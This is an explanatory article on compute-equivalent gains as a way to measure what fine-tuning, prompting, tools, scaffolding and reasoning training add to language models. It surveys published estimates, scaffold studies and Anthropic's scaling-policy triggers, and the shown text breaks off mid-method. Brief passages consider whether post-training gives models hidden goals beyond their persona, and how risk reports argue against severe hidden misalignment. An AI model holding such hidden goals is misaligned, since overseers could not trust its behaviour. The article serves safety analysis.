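# Compute-equivalent gains as a measure of what post-training contributes

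## What a compute-equivalent gain is

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves a language model. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase the computation in the model's initial training to get the same improvement without the technique. A technique with a CEG of 5 on some test raises the score on that test by as much as five times the training computation would. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare methods whose inventors had reported results on different tests in different units.

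Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human text, such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to change the model's behavior. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Davidson and colleagues use the term broadly, so they also count prompts, tools and scaffolding, which is software around a model that splits up tasks or calls it repeatedly.

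Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. When they train several base models of one design with increasing amounts of compute and test each one, the scores usually rise fairly regularly. The curve fitted to these scores is that family's scaling curve. Over a limited range, it is often close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. On a test with a maximum score, the line must eventually bend, so some researchers fit an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes a better method as shifting the curve to the left, because the same score now needs less compute. The CEG is the size of that shift.

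### The definition in four steps

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain as follows.

1. Train a model with compute C, without the method, and record its score p. The training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would have reached p.
2. Record the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C and with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the same family, still without the method and still trained optimally, would reach p*.
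4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The third step is difficult because researchers don't usually train the larger model just to find out. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with the method beat a larger one without it, and the ratio of the two models' compute gave a lower bound on the CEG. Where a paper reported the plain model at three or more sizes, they could fit a scaling curve and read C′ off it.

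An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a family of base models scores 50% on a test at 10²³ FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute:

score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 10²³)

Fine-tuning lifts the 10²³ FLOP model to 57%. A base model reaches 57% when log₁₀(C′ / 10²³) = 0.7, so C′ is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and the CEG is 5. On any straight-line curve of this kind, with a slope of b points per tenfold increase,

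CEG = 10^((p* − p) / b)

The slope is in the exponent, so the CEG is very sensitive to it. If the invented family gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 7-point improvement would have a CEG of about 25. At 1 point per tenfold increase, the CEG would be ten million. A very high CEG may therefore come from a strong method or from a test on which more pretraining hardly helps, as Davidson and colleagues warn. If the base family's curve levels off below p*, no finite C′ exists. The same is true when a bare model cannot do the task at all, as with many tasks people give AI agents.

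### Benchmark, model family and scale

The result depends on a curve, so it applies only to one test, one family of models and one amount of compute. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clean example in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, because they trained the whole family themselves. They pretrained five models of increasing size and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. They also let each model look up passages from its own pretraining datasets while it answered, a technique called retrieval. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the base models' scores and used it to find how much compute a base model would need to match each model with retrieval.

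| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Base model | With retrieval | Compute to match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 2.98 × 10²² | 5.28 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 1.36 × 10²³ | 7.17 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 3.34 × 10²³ | 4.74 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 7.35 × 10²³ | 4.23 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.11 × 10²⁴ | 2.88 |

The average gain is 4.86, but the gain at the largest scale is well below that. The gain first rises from 5.28 to 7.17, which Fang and colleagues read as a sign that retrieval benefits from better base models. That reading is shaky because their fitted curve misses the two smallest base models by about two points, in opposite directions. Placing each base model on the curve by its own score, instead of by its actual compute, gives gains of roughly 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9, and the rise disappears. On either calculation,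 the compute-equivalent gain from retrieval is about half as large at the largest scale as at the smallest.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. With a separate curve for each group of MMLU subjects, the average gain from retrieval was 2.5 in the humanities, 3.5 in the social sciences, 6.2 in science and mathematics, and 9.3 in the remaining subjects. The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, although the models, method and exam were the same.

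The estimate also depends on the model family. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from asking a model to reason step by step, using Anthropic's models instead of Google's PaLM, most of the new figures were far smaller. The tests were also different, so the family does not explain the whole drop. The researchers also suspected that Google had trained some of the PaLM models on too little text for their size. If the largest model performs below its potential, the curve is too flat, which inflates the CEG.

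If we pool families to get a better curve, several values of C′ may fit the same score, or none may, because base models with more compute often score lower than base models from other families with less. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of base models with the best post-trained models built on a given amount of compute. The gap between the two also varies from task to task.

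### Compute to match and compute saved

The definition above fixes the compute and measures how much more the plain family would need to catch up ("compute to match"). Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally fix the score and measure how much less compute a model with the method would need ("compute saved").

If fine-tuned models in the invented example also gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the two curves are parallel. A fine-tuned model reaches the base model's 50% at 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the original compute, so both definitions give 5. If fine-tuned models instead gain 14 points per tenfold increase, the compute to match at 10²³ FLOP is still a factor of 5, because the base curve has not moved. But fine-tuned models' scores now drop faster as compute decreases, so they reach 50% only at about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the compute saved is a factor of 3.2.

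Every matched pair of models yields one ratio, but the two definitions assign it to different budgets, so the definitions agree at every scale only if the gain is the same at every scale. For example, Fang and colleagues' retrieval model at 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP matched the score their fitted curve gives for a base model at 7.35 × 10²³ FLOP, a ratio of 4.23. That ratio is both the compute to match at the smaller budget and the compute saved at the larger one. The compute to match at the larger budget, however, is 2.88. Some of the difference is scatter, since the base model they trained at that budget scored 76.3%, while the curve gives 77.7%.

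*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) deals with this by replacing the single number with a function of the compute budget. It defines f(C) so that a new training method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as an old method with compute C. A single CEG is the value of f at one chosen budget.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on pretraining rather than post-training, but the results show how much a compute-equivalent gain can vary. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network, and measured how well each predicted text. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient threshold of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. The baseline matters just as much. They also considered a series of ever larger Transformers, all with the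 same efficiency improvement, a division into specialised sub-networks. The gain of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

### Cost, gain and change

A method's compute-equivalent gain is different from the compute it uses and from how much it changes the model, though discussions of post-training easily confuse the three. Davidson and colleagues reported compute use and gain separately. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, while most of the methods they surveyed had gains above 5. They also recorded inference compute, the compute a model uses each time it answers, separately, because some methods need no extra training but increase the compute used for every answer, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

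How much a method changes a model is harder to express because there is no agreed unit. It could be measured by how far the model's weights moved, how many of its answers changed, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing its skill. Retrieval has a gain of 3 to 7 without changing the weights at all. Fang and colleagues also counted changed answers, and found that going from a model with 6.4 billion weights to one with 12.6 billion changed the answers to 39.7% of the MMLU questions, while adding retrieval changed 28.1%. They concluded that retrieval affects a model's behaviour less than an increase in size does.

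A model can also change without a matching compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues mention instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and constitutional AI, which trains it to follow a written set of principles. They write that both make a model more useful without improving the efficiency of pretraining.

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries. Its dispositions are what it tends to do, including the values and aims its behaviour expresses. Two models may solve the same share of mathematics problems, for example, while only one admits when it is guessing. Davidson and colleagues designed the CEG to measure capabilities, and they excluded tests of fairness, alignment and safety as less related to capabilities. This was sensible for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, but it means that a CEG is normally calculated from scores that were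 not meant to measure changes in values.

### The human-prior argument

The distinction between capability and disposition matters when people predict a model's values from the relative size of its training stages. According to the human-prior argument, a model keeps humanlike values because its reinforcement learning is small compared with its pretraining on human text.

To continue a story or a forum thread well, a model has to represent the people in it, including their beliefs, intentions and habits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls these characters personas. In its account, a base model can simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. The Assistant's traits then largely explain how the finished system behaves. Joe Carlsmith argued in a December 2025 talk on human-likeness in AI alignment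 that, because AIs are pretrained on so much human content, humanlike concepts are at least available to structure their preferences. The animals that evolution shaped, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive.

None of these people treats the matter as settled. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems will end up with strange motives, because their cognition is so unlike ours and some of their behaviour is already odd. In its summary of the persona selection model, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, beyond the persona's.

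The argument depends on what "small" means, and raw compute is the obvious measure. A comment on the LessWrong post of *The Persona Selection Model* cites AI 2027, a scenario forecast in which reinforcement learning starts to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes that of pretraining. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, one participant instead considers what share of a model's goals and capabilities comes from pretraining. They would be "somewhat comforted" by proof that the share is 99%, but concede that such a percentage is poorly specified.

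A method that uses little compute can have a large effect, so raw compute can understate its contribution. Another hypothetical model has 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. By raw compute, reinforcement learning is 1% as large as pretraining, and the human prior seems to dominate. But if the reinforcement learning has a CEG of 10, about the figure that Epoch AI lists for early reasoning models, the model scores like a base model with 10²⁶ FLOP. In compute-equivalents, reinforcement learning has then added nine times as much as pretraining supplied, and the human prior no longer seems to dominate. Someone who thinks a method's effect matters more than the compute it uses has a reason to prefer compute-equivalents.

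However, the extra compute in C′ is hypothetical, and Davidson and colleagues assume it would go into more training on the same kind of data as before, mostly human text. The base model with 10²⁶ FLOP would have reached its score by learning more from people's writing. The model with reinforcement learning reached the same score by a different route, so the equal scores alone don't show how far either model's dispositions have moved. The CEG can stand in for raw compute in the human-prior argument only if it tracks that movement at least roughly. Testing whether it does requires measuring the behaviour of actual models as well as their skill.

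## The 2023 survey of fine-tuning, prompting, tools and scaffolding

Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain in a 2023 survey of fourteen techniques. For each technique, they estimated the gain from published results, as well as the one-time compute for any fine-tuning and the compute added to each answer.

The 2023 survey sorted the techniques into five categories. Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the model's input text, for example by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements use software to organise the model's work. Solution-choice enhancements have the model produce many answers and then pick one. Data enhancements supply better fine-tuning data.

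Some of the gains are above 20, and Davidson and colleagues put the typical range at 5 to 30 in a summary for Epoch AI. The table lists eight of the techniques, leaving out InstructGPT and WebGPT, whose largest gains are in users' preferences and truthfulness.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none in translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
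| RETRO: looking up similar text while predicting | over 43 on one collection of text; almost none on two others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
| Few-shot prompting: solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on a set of language tasks; about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought: reasoning step by step | about 9 on several tests; far less with other models | none | up to 10 times |
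| LATS: an agent that searches among possible actions | over 10 on programming problems | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier: a second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | about 10% | unchanged |
| Orca: fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

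Several of these figures are ratios between the sizes of available models. A direct comparison cannot give a figure above the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the family. Google trained PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (weights) on the same amount of text, so the three models' compute is proportional to their size. The 9 for chain of thought is 540 divided by 62, and the 67 for Minerva is 540 divided by 8. Both figures of 26 are the ratio between two sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. "Over 26" means that a smaller model using the technique beat the largest one available for comparison, and it is unknown how much larger a model it could have beaten.

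When several pairs of models qualified on the same test, Davidson and colleagues kept the pair with the highest ratio unless they had a specific reason to reject it. This makes sense for a lower bound, but if a technique helps more at some scales than others, the rule selects the scale at which it helps most.

### Toolformer and the mathematics verifier

Toolformer can call five tools: a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Its inventors started from GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters whose pretraining took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, each with 128 examples of 1,024 tokens, or about 260 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning used

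6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is just under 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

On tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The gain is therefore more than

(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

On question answering, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with OPT, a plain model with 66 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training. The same division gives a gain of over 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation system. Its gain therefore ranges from 1 to over 20, depending on the test.

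GPT-J, GPT-3 and OPT come from different organisations and differ in more than compute, so they do not lie on one scaling curve. Davidson and colleagues identify this weakness in two estimates, those for Toolformer and Orca. Toolformer also improved on a narrower range of tasks, those where one of its tools could do part of the work, whereas a base model with twenty times the compute would improve at most things.

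The verifier comes from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2021 wanted GPT-3 models to solve school-level word problems. They let a model attempt 7,500 training problems 100 times each, and then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which attempts were correct. At about 200 tokens per attempt, this copy, the verifier, trained on

7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens

which is 0.05% of the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's pretraining. For each test problem the original model wrote 100 solutions, the verifier rated them all, and the system submitted the one with the highest rating. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the compute of writing one.

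A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier solved more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues give this ratio as 26, which fits the 6.7 billion parameters they list elsewhere for a GPT-3 model of the smaller size. Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned the larger model to solve the same training problems, so the 26 measures what the verifier adds to ordinary fine-tuning.

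Whether the gain is that large depends on how well OpenAI had trained the larger model. In another calculation, Davidson and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the compute in FLOP. By that rule, the best number for GPT-3's compute is about 1.1 trillion, almost four times as many as OpenAI used. The small model was trained on somewhat more tokens than the rule gives. A well-trained model with 26 times the small model's compute would have scored higher than GPT-3, and might have beaten the small model with its verifier. So "over 26" is a lower bound for the GPT-3 family, but not necessarily for an optimally trained family.

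Lightman and colleagues improved on the method in 2023 by training the verifier on human judgments of every step in a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer was right. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with some 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. Fine-tuning used about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. The survey's cost columns count only compute, so they leave out the work of producing the 800,000 human labels in the training data, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per label.

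### Minerva, chain of thought and the limits of extrapolation

Google's Minerva is PaLM trained further on 118 gigabytes of scientific and mathematical text. Ordinary cleaning software strips many symbols out of such text, so the researchers wrote procedures that kept the formulas. The fine-tuning took about a tenth of PaLM's pretraining compute, by far the highest share in the table.

On the two hardest tests, MATH (competition problems) and OCWCourses (university problems), the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which gives the lower bound of 67. On GSM8K (the school problems that Cobbe and colleagues used) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the middle-sized Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, so the gain there is less than 9. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a log-linear curve to the three PaLM models and used it to calculate exact values, once for fine-tuning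 alone and once with majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer.

| Test | Fine-tuning, direct comparison | Fine-tuning, fitted curve | Fine-tuning and majority voting, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | over 67 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | over 67 | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | under 9 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | under 9 | 5 | 12 |

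On the easier tests the two methods agree, because Minerva's scores lie within the range that the PaLM models cover. On MATH the scores lie far above that range. The largest PaLM has only 67 times the compute of the smallest, so a gain of 1.2 million, even for the smallest Minerva, would require a model with about 18,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM. No one knows whether the line stays straight that far. On a hard test, scores often stay nearly flat among small models and climb faster among larger ones, so a straight line fitted to the flat part puts C′ much too high. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and conclude that the log-linear model does not describe the real curve. In their main table, they report the cautious bound of 67 for fine-tuning, but for fine-tuning with majority voting they report "over 2,000" on both mathematics tests, which can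 only come from the fitted curves.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the opposite problem, which is that the models differ too little. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model solves more problems if its prompt contains a few examples of step-by-step reasoning. The method needs no training, but the model writes up to ten times as much text. On two tests of mathematical word problems and one about sports, the method improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a gain of about 9. The gain was over 67 on a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several words. It was smaller on the other tests of mathematics and common sense.

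With Anthropic's models, of 52 and 175 billion parameters, the gain from reasoning step by step was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the technique raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the calculated gain was 0.05, equivalent to making the model twenty times smaller. Without the technique, the larger model had done worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and assigned better scores to smaller models. Davidson and colleagues dismiss the value as meaningless. Their procedure specifies at least three model sizes for fitting a curve, but they had only two here.

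Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought range from 1.2 to over 67, and the survey's main table lists the higher ones. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference to the undertrained PaLM models and to the choice of tests, since the second set of tests contains less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

### Scaffolding and the LATS agent

Scaffolding can split up tasks, call the model repeatedly, save the model's notes, run the code it writes and give it the results. AutoGPT, a popular program in 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of subtasks, rank them and work through them.

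The survey gives a gain for only one scaffold, LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. LATS treats a task as a tree of possible actions. The model proposes several next steps and tries each one, for example by running a program it has written. The software then estimates the value of each step from the outcome, the model's own assessment and its reflections on earlier failures, and uses these estimates to choose which branch to explore next. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice per option, once to write and once to reflect. That is up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls, compared with one for a plain answer.

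With LATS, GPT-3.5 solved more of these problems than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of either model, so Davidson and colleagues used common estimates of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. By these estimates, the compute-equivalent gain is above 10.

This figure is more uncertain than its place in the table suggests. OpenAI had already post-trained both models, in ways that may have differed, so pretraining compute may not be the only difference between them. Some of the gain may also come from the number of attempts rather than the search procedure. In Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, a 300-million-parameter model with a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand attempts. By the survey's calculation, a thousandfold increase in attempts was worth over 100 times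 the training compute. A fair test of the search procedure would compare LATS with a plain model that also gets 80 attempts and some way to choose among them.

For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Davidson and colleagues had to extrapolate. In one paper, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompts, so they assumed a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. In another, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32. ReAct is a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The difference of 39 points gives

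10^(39/15) ≈ 400

The survey calls this estimate very uncertain because two data points determine the slope, and it leaves the estimate out of its main table. If the true slope were 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain would be about 90-fold, and if it were 10 points, about 8,000-fold. The estimate also combines two different baselines. The 39 points measure the advantage of one scaffold over another, since ReAct is itself a scaffold, while the slope comes from models with no scaffold.

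The survey gives no figure for most scaffolds. The published results were too sparse for some, such as Tree of Thoughts, which searches among lines of reasoning, and Parsel, which splits a programming problem into small functions. Other scaffolds make possible tasks that a model alone cannot do at any size, so their compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs and keeping the ones that work, and an agent by Boiko and colleagues that planned chemical syntheses and sent commands to laboratory equipment.

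Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers could look for more tests like HumanEval, on which bare models can compete with agents, or use a simple agent as the baseline and measure how much a better scaffold adds. The second approach would require running the simple agent on models of several sizes, and hardly anyone had published such data in 2023.

### Measurements of scaffolding since 2023

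METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, used an approach fairly close to the second one. It ran agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a misconfigured computer or answering hard science questions with web access. In the simplest scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, while the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added 25 percentage points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

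METR then improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and editing files, adjusted the prompts, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings. At every step, the agent proposed eight actions and carried out the one the reward model rated highest. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

METR did not convert these results into compute-equivalent gains, but they can be converted roughly. If GPT-4 had ten times the compute of GPT-3.5 Turbo, as in the survey's calculation for LATS, then OpenAI's post-training was equivalent to about 10 times as much compute on these tasks, and METR's 8 points to about twice as much. Both estimates could easily be wrong. METR had developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4, which may have exaggerated the gap between the two models and so made both factors too small. But METR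 spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the starting score of 5% may be too low, which would make the factor of 10 too large.

The jump from 5% to 30% also combines two changes that a success rate does not separate. A base model has had no training in carrying out instructions, so it can fail a task it has the knowledge to solve. After post-training, it may be better at acting as an agent, and it is also far more likely to attempt what the prompt asks.

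METR could not test LATS because the published versions of LATS and similar agents assume that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. This is another reason for caution about the 2023 figures, since an agent with feedback has information that a model answering once does not. METR also tried AutoGPT and a widely used version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

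Later studies compare scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five recent models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan before it acted. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points higher than the worst on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and the difference was 14 points when those were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

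Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, however, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. The ReAct agent also had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two, so part of the 28 points may be due to tools rather than to the way the scaffold organised the work. Starace also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with little effort at elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. (Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it.)

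METR (2026) found much smaller differences. It compared the scaffolds of two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in a METR scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, while in its tests the agents work without human input.

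Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at price as well as accuracy, using a public leaderboard that runs 18 models in more than one scaffold. In some cases, a scaffold built for a particular test reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. In their data, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model did. On one scientific test, a specialised scaffold made every model both cheaper and more accurate, but on GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. They stress that nearly everything in the analysis is relative to one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model must write Python code for every action. The same scaffolds would have looked better against a weaker baseline.

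These results are compatible if a poor scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance while a good one is hard to improve on. METR compared scaffolds that competent teams had already refined, on models with extensive post-training, and found little difference. The large differences appear in comparisons where one side has an awkward interface, different tools or little tuning. This interpretation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

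None of them yields a compute-equivalent gain. A factor of 100 in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis is a saving in the price of running a model, which has no fixed relation to pretraining compute. Calculating a gain would require running the same scaffold on models of one family with different amounts of pretraining, but the companies that sell the leading models do not publish how much compute they used to train them. There is therefore still no other estimate to compare with the survey's lower bound of 10 for LATS, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as "approximately" 10.

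### Combining gains

Developers usually apply many techniques to one model, so the combined effect matters more in practice than any single gain. The simplest way to estimate it is to multiply the individual gains, which on a log-linear curve is correct only if the improvements in the score add up. In the invented family from the previous section, the score rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a technique that adds 7 points has a gain of 5. If two such techniques help with different questions, they add 14 points together, and the combined gain is 25. If they mostly help with the same questions and add 9 points together, the combined gain is about 8.

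Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish in this way when several techniques target the same task. They could not test this because few papers report results for techniques both separately and together. Their largest gains come from combinations, such as Minerva with majority voting, but they trust those figures least. In the Minerva data, such factors vary widely across benchmarks, even when the same technique is added to the same models. Dividing the fitted values with majority voting by those without it gives a factor of 1.2 on GSM8K, 2.4 on MMLU, 36 on OCWCourses and about 700 on MATH.

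Two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel later worked with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, to extend the survey's data and estimate how fast the gains grow over time. They wanted to forecast how much more capable a model becomes in the years after its release as people find better ways to use it. This matters most for a model whose weights are public or stolen, because no one can withdraw it.

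They described their results as very rough. Many of their parameters were guesses, and the calculation relied on an "average task" that they could not define well. They mainly concluded that the existing data cannot support such a forecast. They recommended experiments on how techniques combine, along with direct tests of dangerous capabilities that would not use the compute-equivalent gain.

### Safety buffers and Anthropic's effective-compute trigger

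Safety policies need to allow for techniques that appear after developers test a model, because people keep using it for months or years. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators apply the best available enhancements when they look for dangerous capabilities, and treat the result as a lower bound. They also propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures take effect below the level of capability considered dangerous. For instance, a developer could count a task as passed if the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten.

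Cheap enhancements also weaken rules that depend on the size of a training run. Few companies can afford to pretrain a leading model, but many people can fine-tune one or write a scaffold. Epoch AI returned to this point in 2025, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Legal thresholds typically apply to the total compute used in pretraining and post-training. A scaffold requires no training compute, so using one to give a model tools could make the model much more useful without raising that total. The article still describes such thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve closer examination.

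Anthropic went furthest in writing a compute-equivalent measure into its rules. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold compute-equivalent buffer between a tested model and a dangerous threshold. About a year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The second version, from October 2024, replaced the number with informal forecasts.

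It kept a different number, which determined when a model needed a full assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model counted as "notably more capable" than the last one assessed if it met either of two conditions:

- On automated tests in areas relevant to risk, it showed an increase of at least 4 times in "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

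If neither condition applied, no further testing was necessary, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order it. Anthropic defined effective compute almost exactly as Davidson and colleagues define their measure, but planned to track it only during pretraining. For post-training, it counted months because it had no metric that could estimate the effect more precisely. The policy linked to Davidson and colleagues' survey for examples of post-training techniques but did not adopt the survey's figures.

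The survey helps explain why. Most of the gains it reports exceed 4, so if they carried over to Anthropic's tests, a single good technique could have triggered a full assessment. But the gains vary too much from test to test for anyone to know whether they carry over. Six months is a crude substitute, though it does not depend on the slope of a curve.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the trigger. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of changes in effective compute. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment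 or automated research. The policy does not define either judgment by a set increase in compute.

Anthropic still uses part of the older approach in a footnote about the pace of AI research. It multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold improvement in algorithms to get a ninefold "effective scaleup", and explains that twice the rate of progress would mean a factor of 81.

The new reports assess what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. In its chapter on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the last argument on experience with earlier models, the training process and direct tests of the models' behaviour.

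## Reasoning training in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The chain-of-thought prompts in the 2023 survey only asked a model to reason step by step. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to do so at length. It fine-tuned the model on written examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for good results using reinforcement learning (reasoning RL). On tests of mathematics and science, o1 scored far higher than the chat model GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although OpenAI had not used much more training compute. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores.

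### Reading the gain off a sigmoid

Ho and Berg's method has four steps.

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of several models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to them.
3. Pick a reasoning model and the non-reasoning model it probably grew out of. Use the curve to find the pretraining compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score.
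4. Divide that figure by the training compute of the non-reasoning model.

A simple sigmoid for a test with scores from 0 to 100 is

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the value of x at which the score is 50, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (100 − score))

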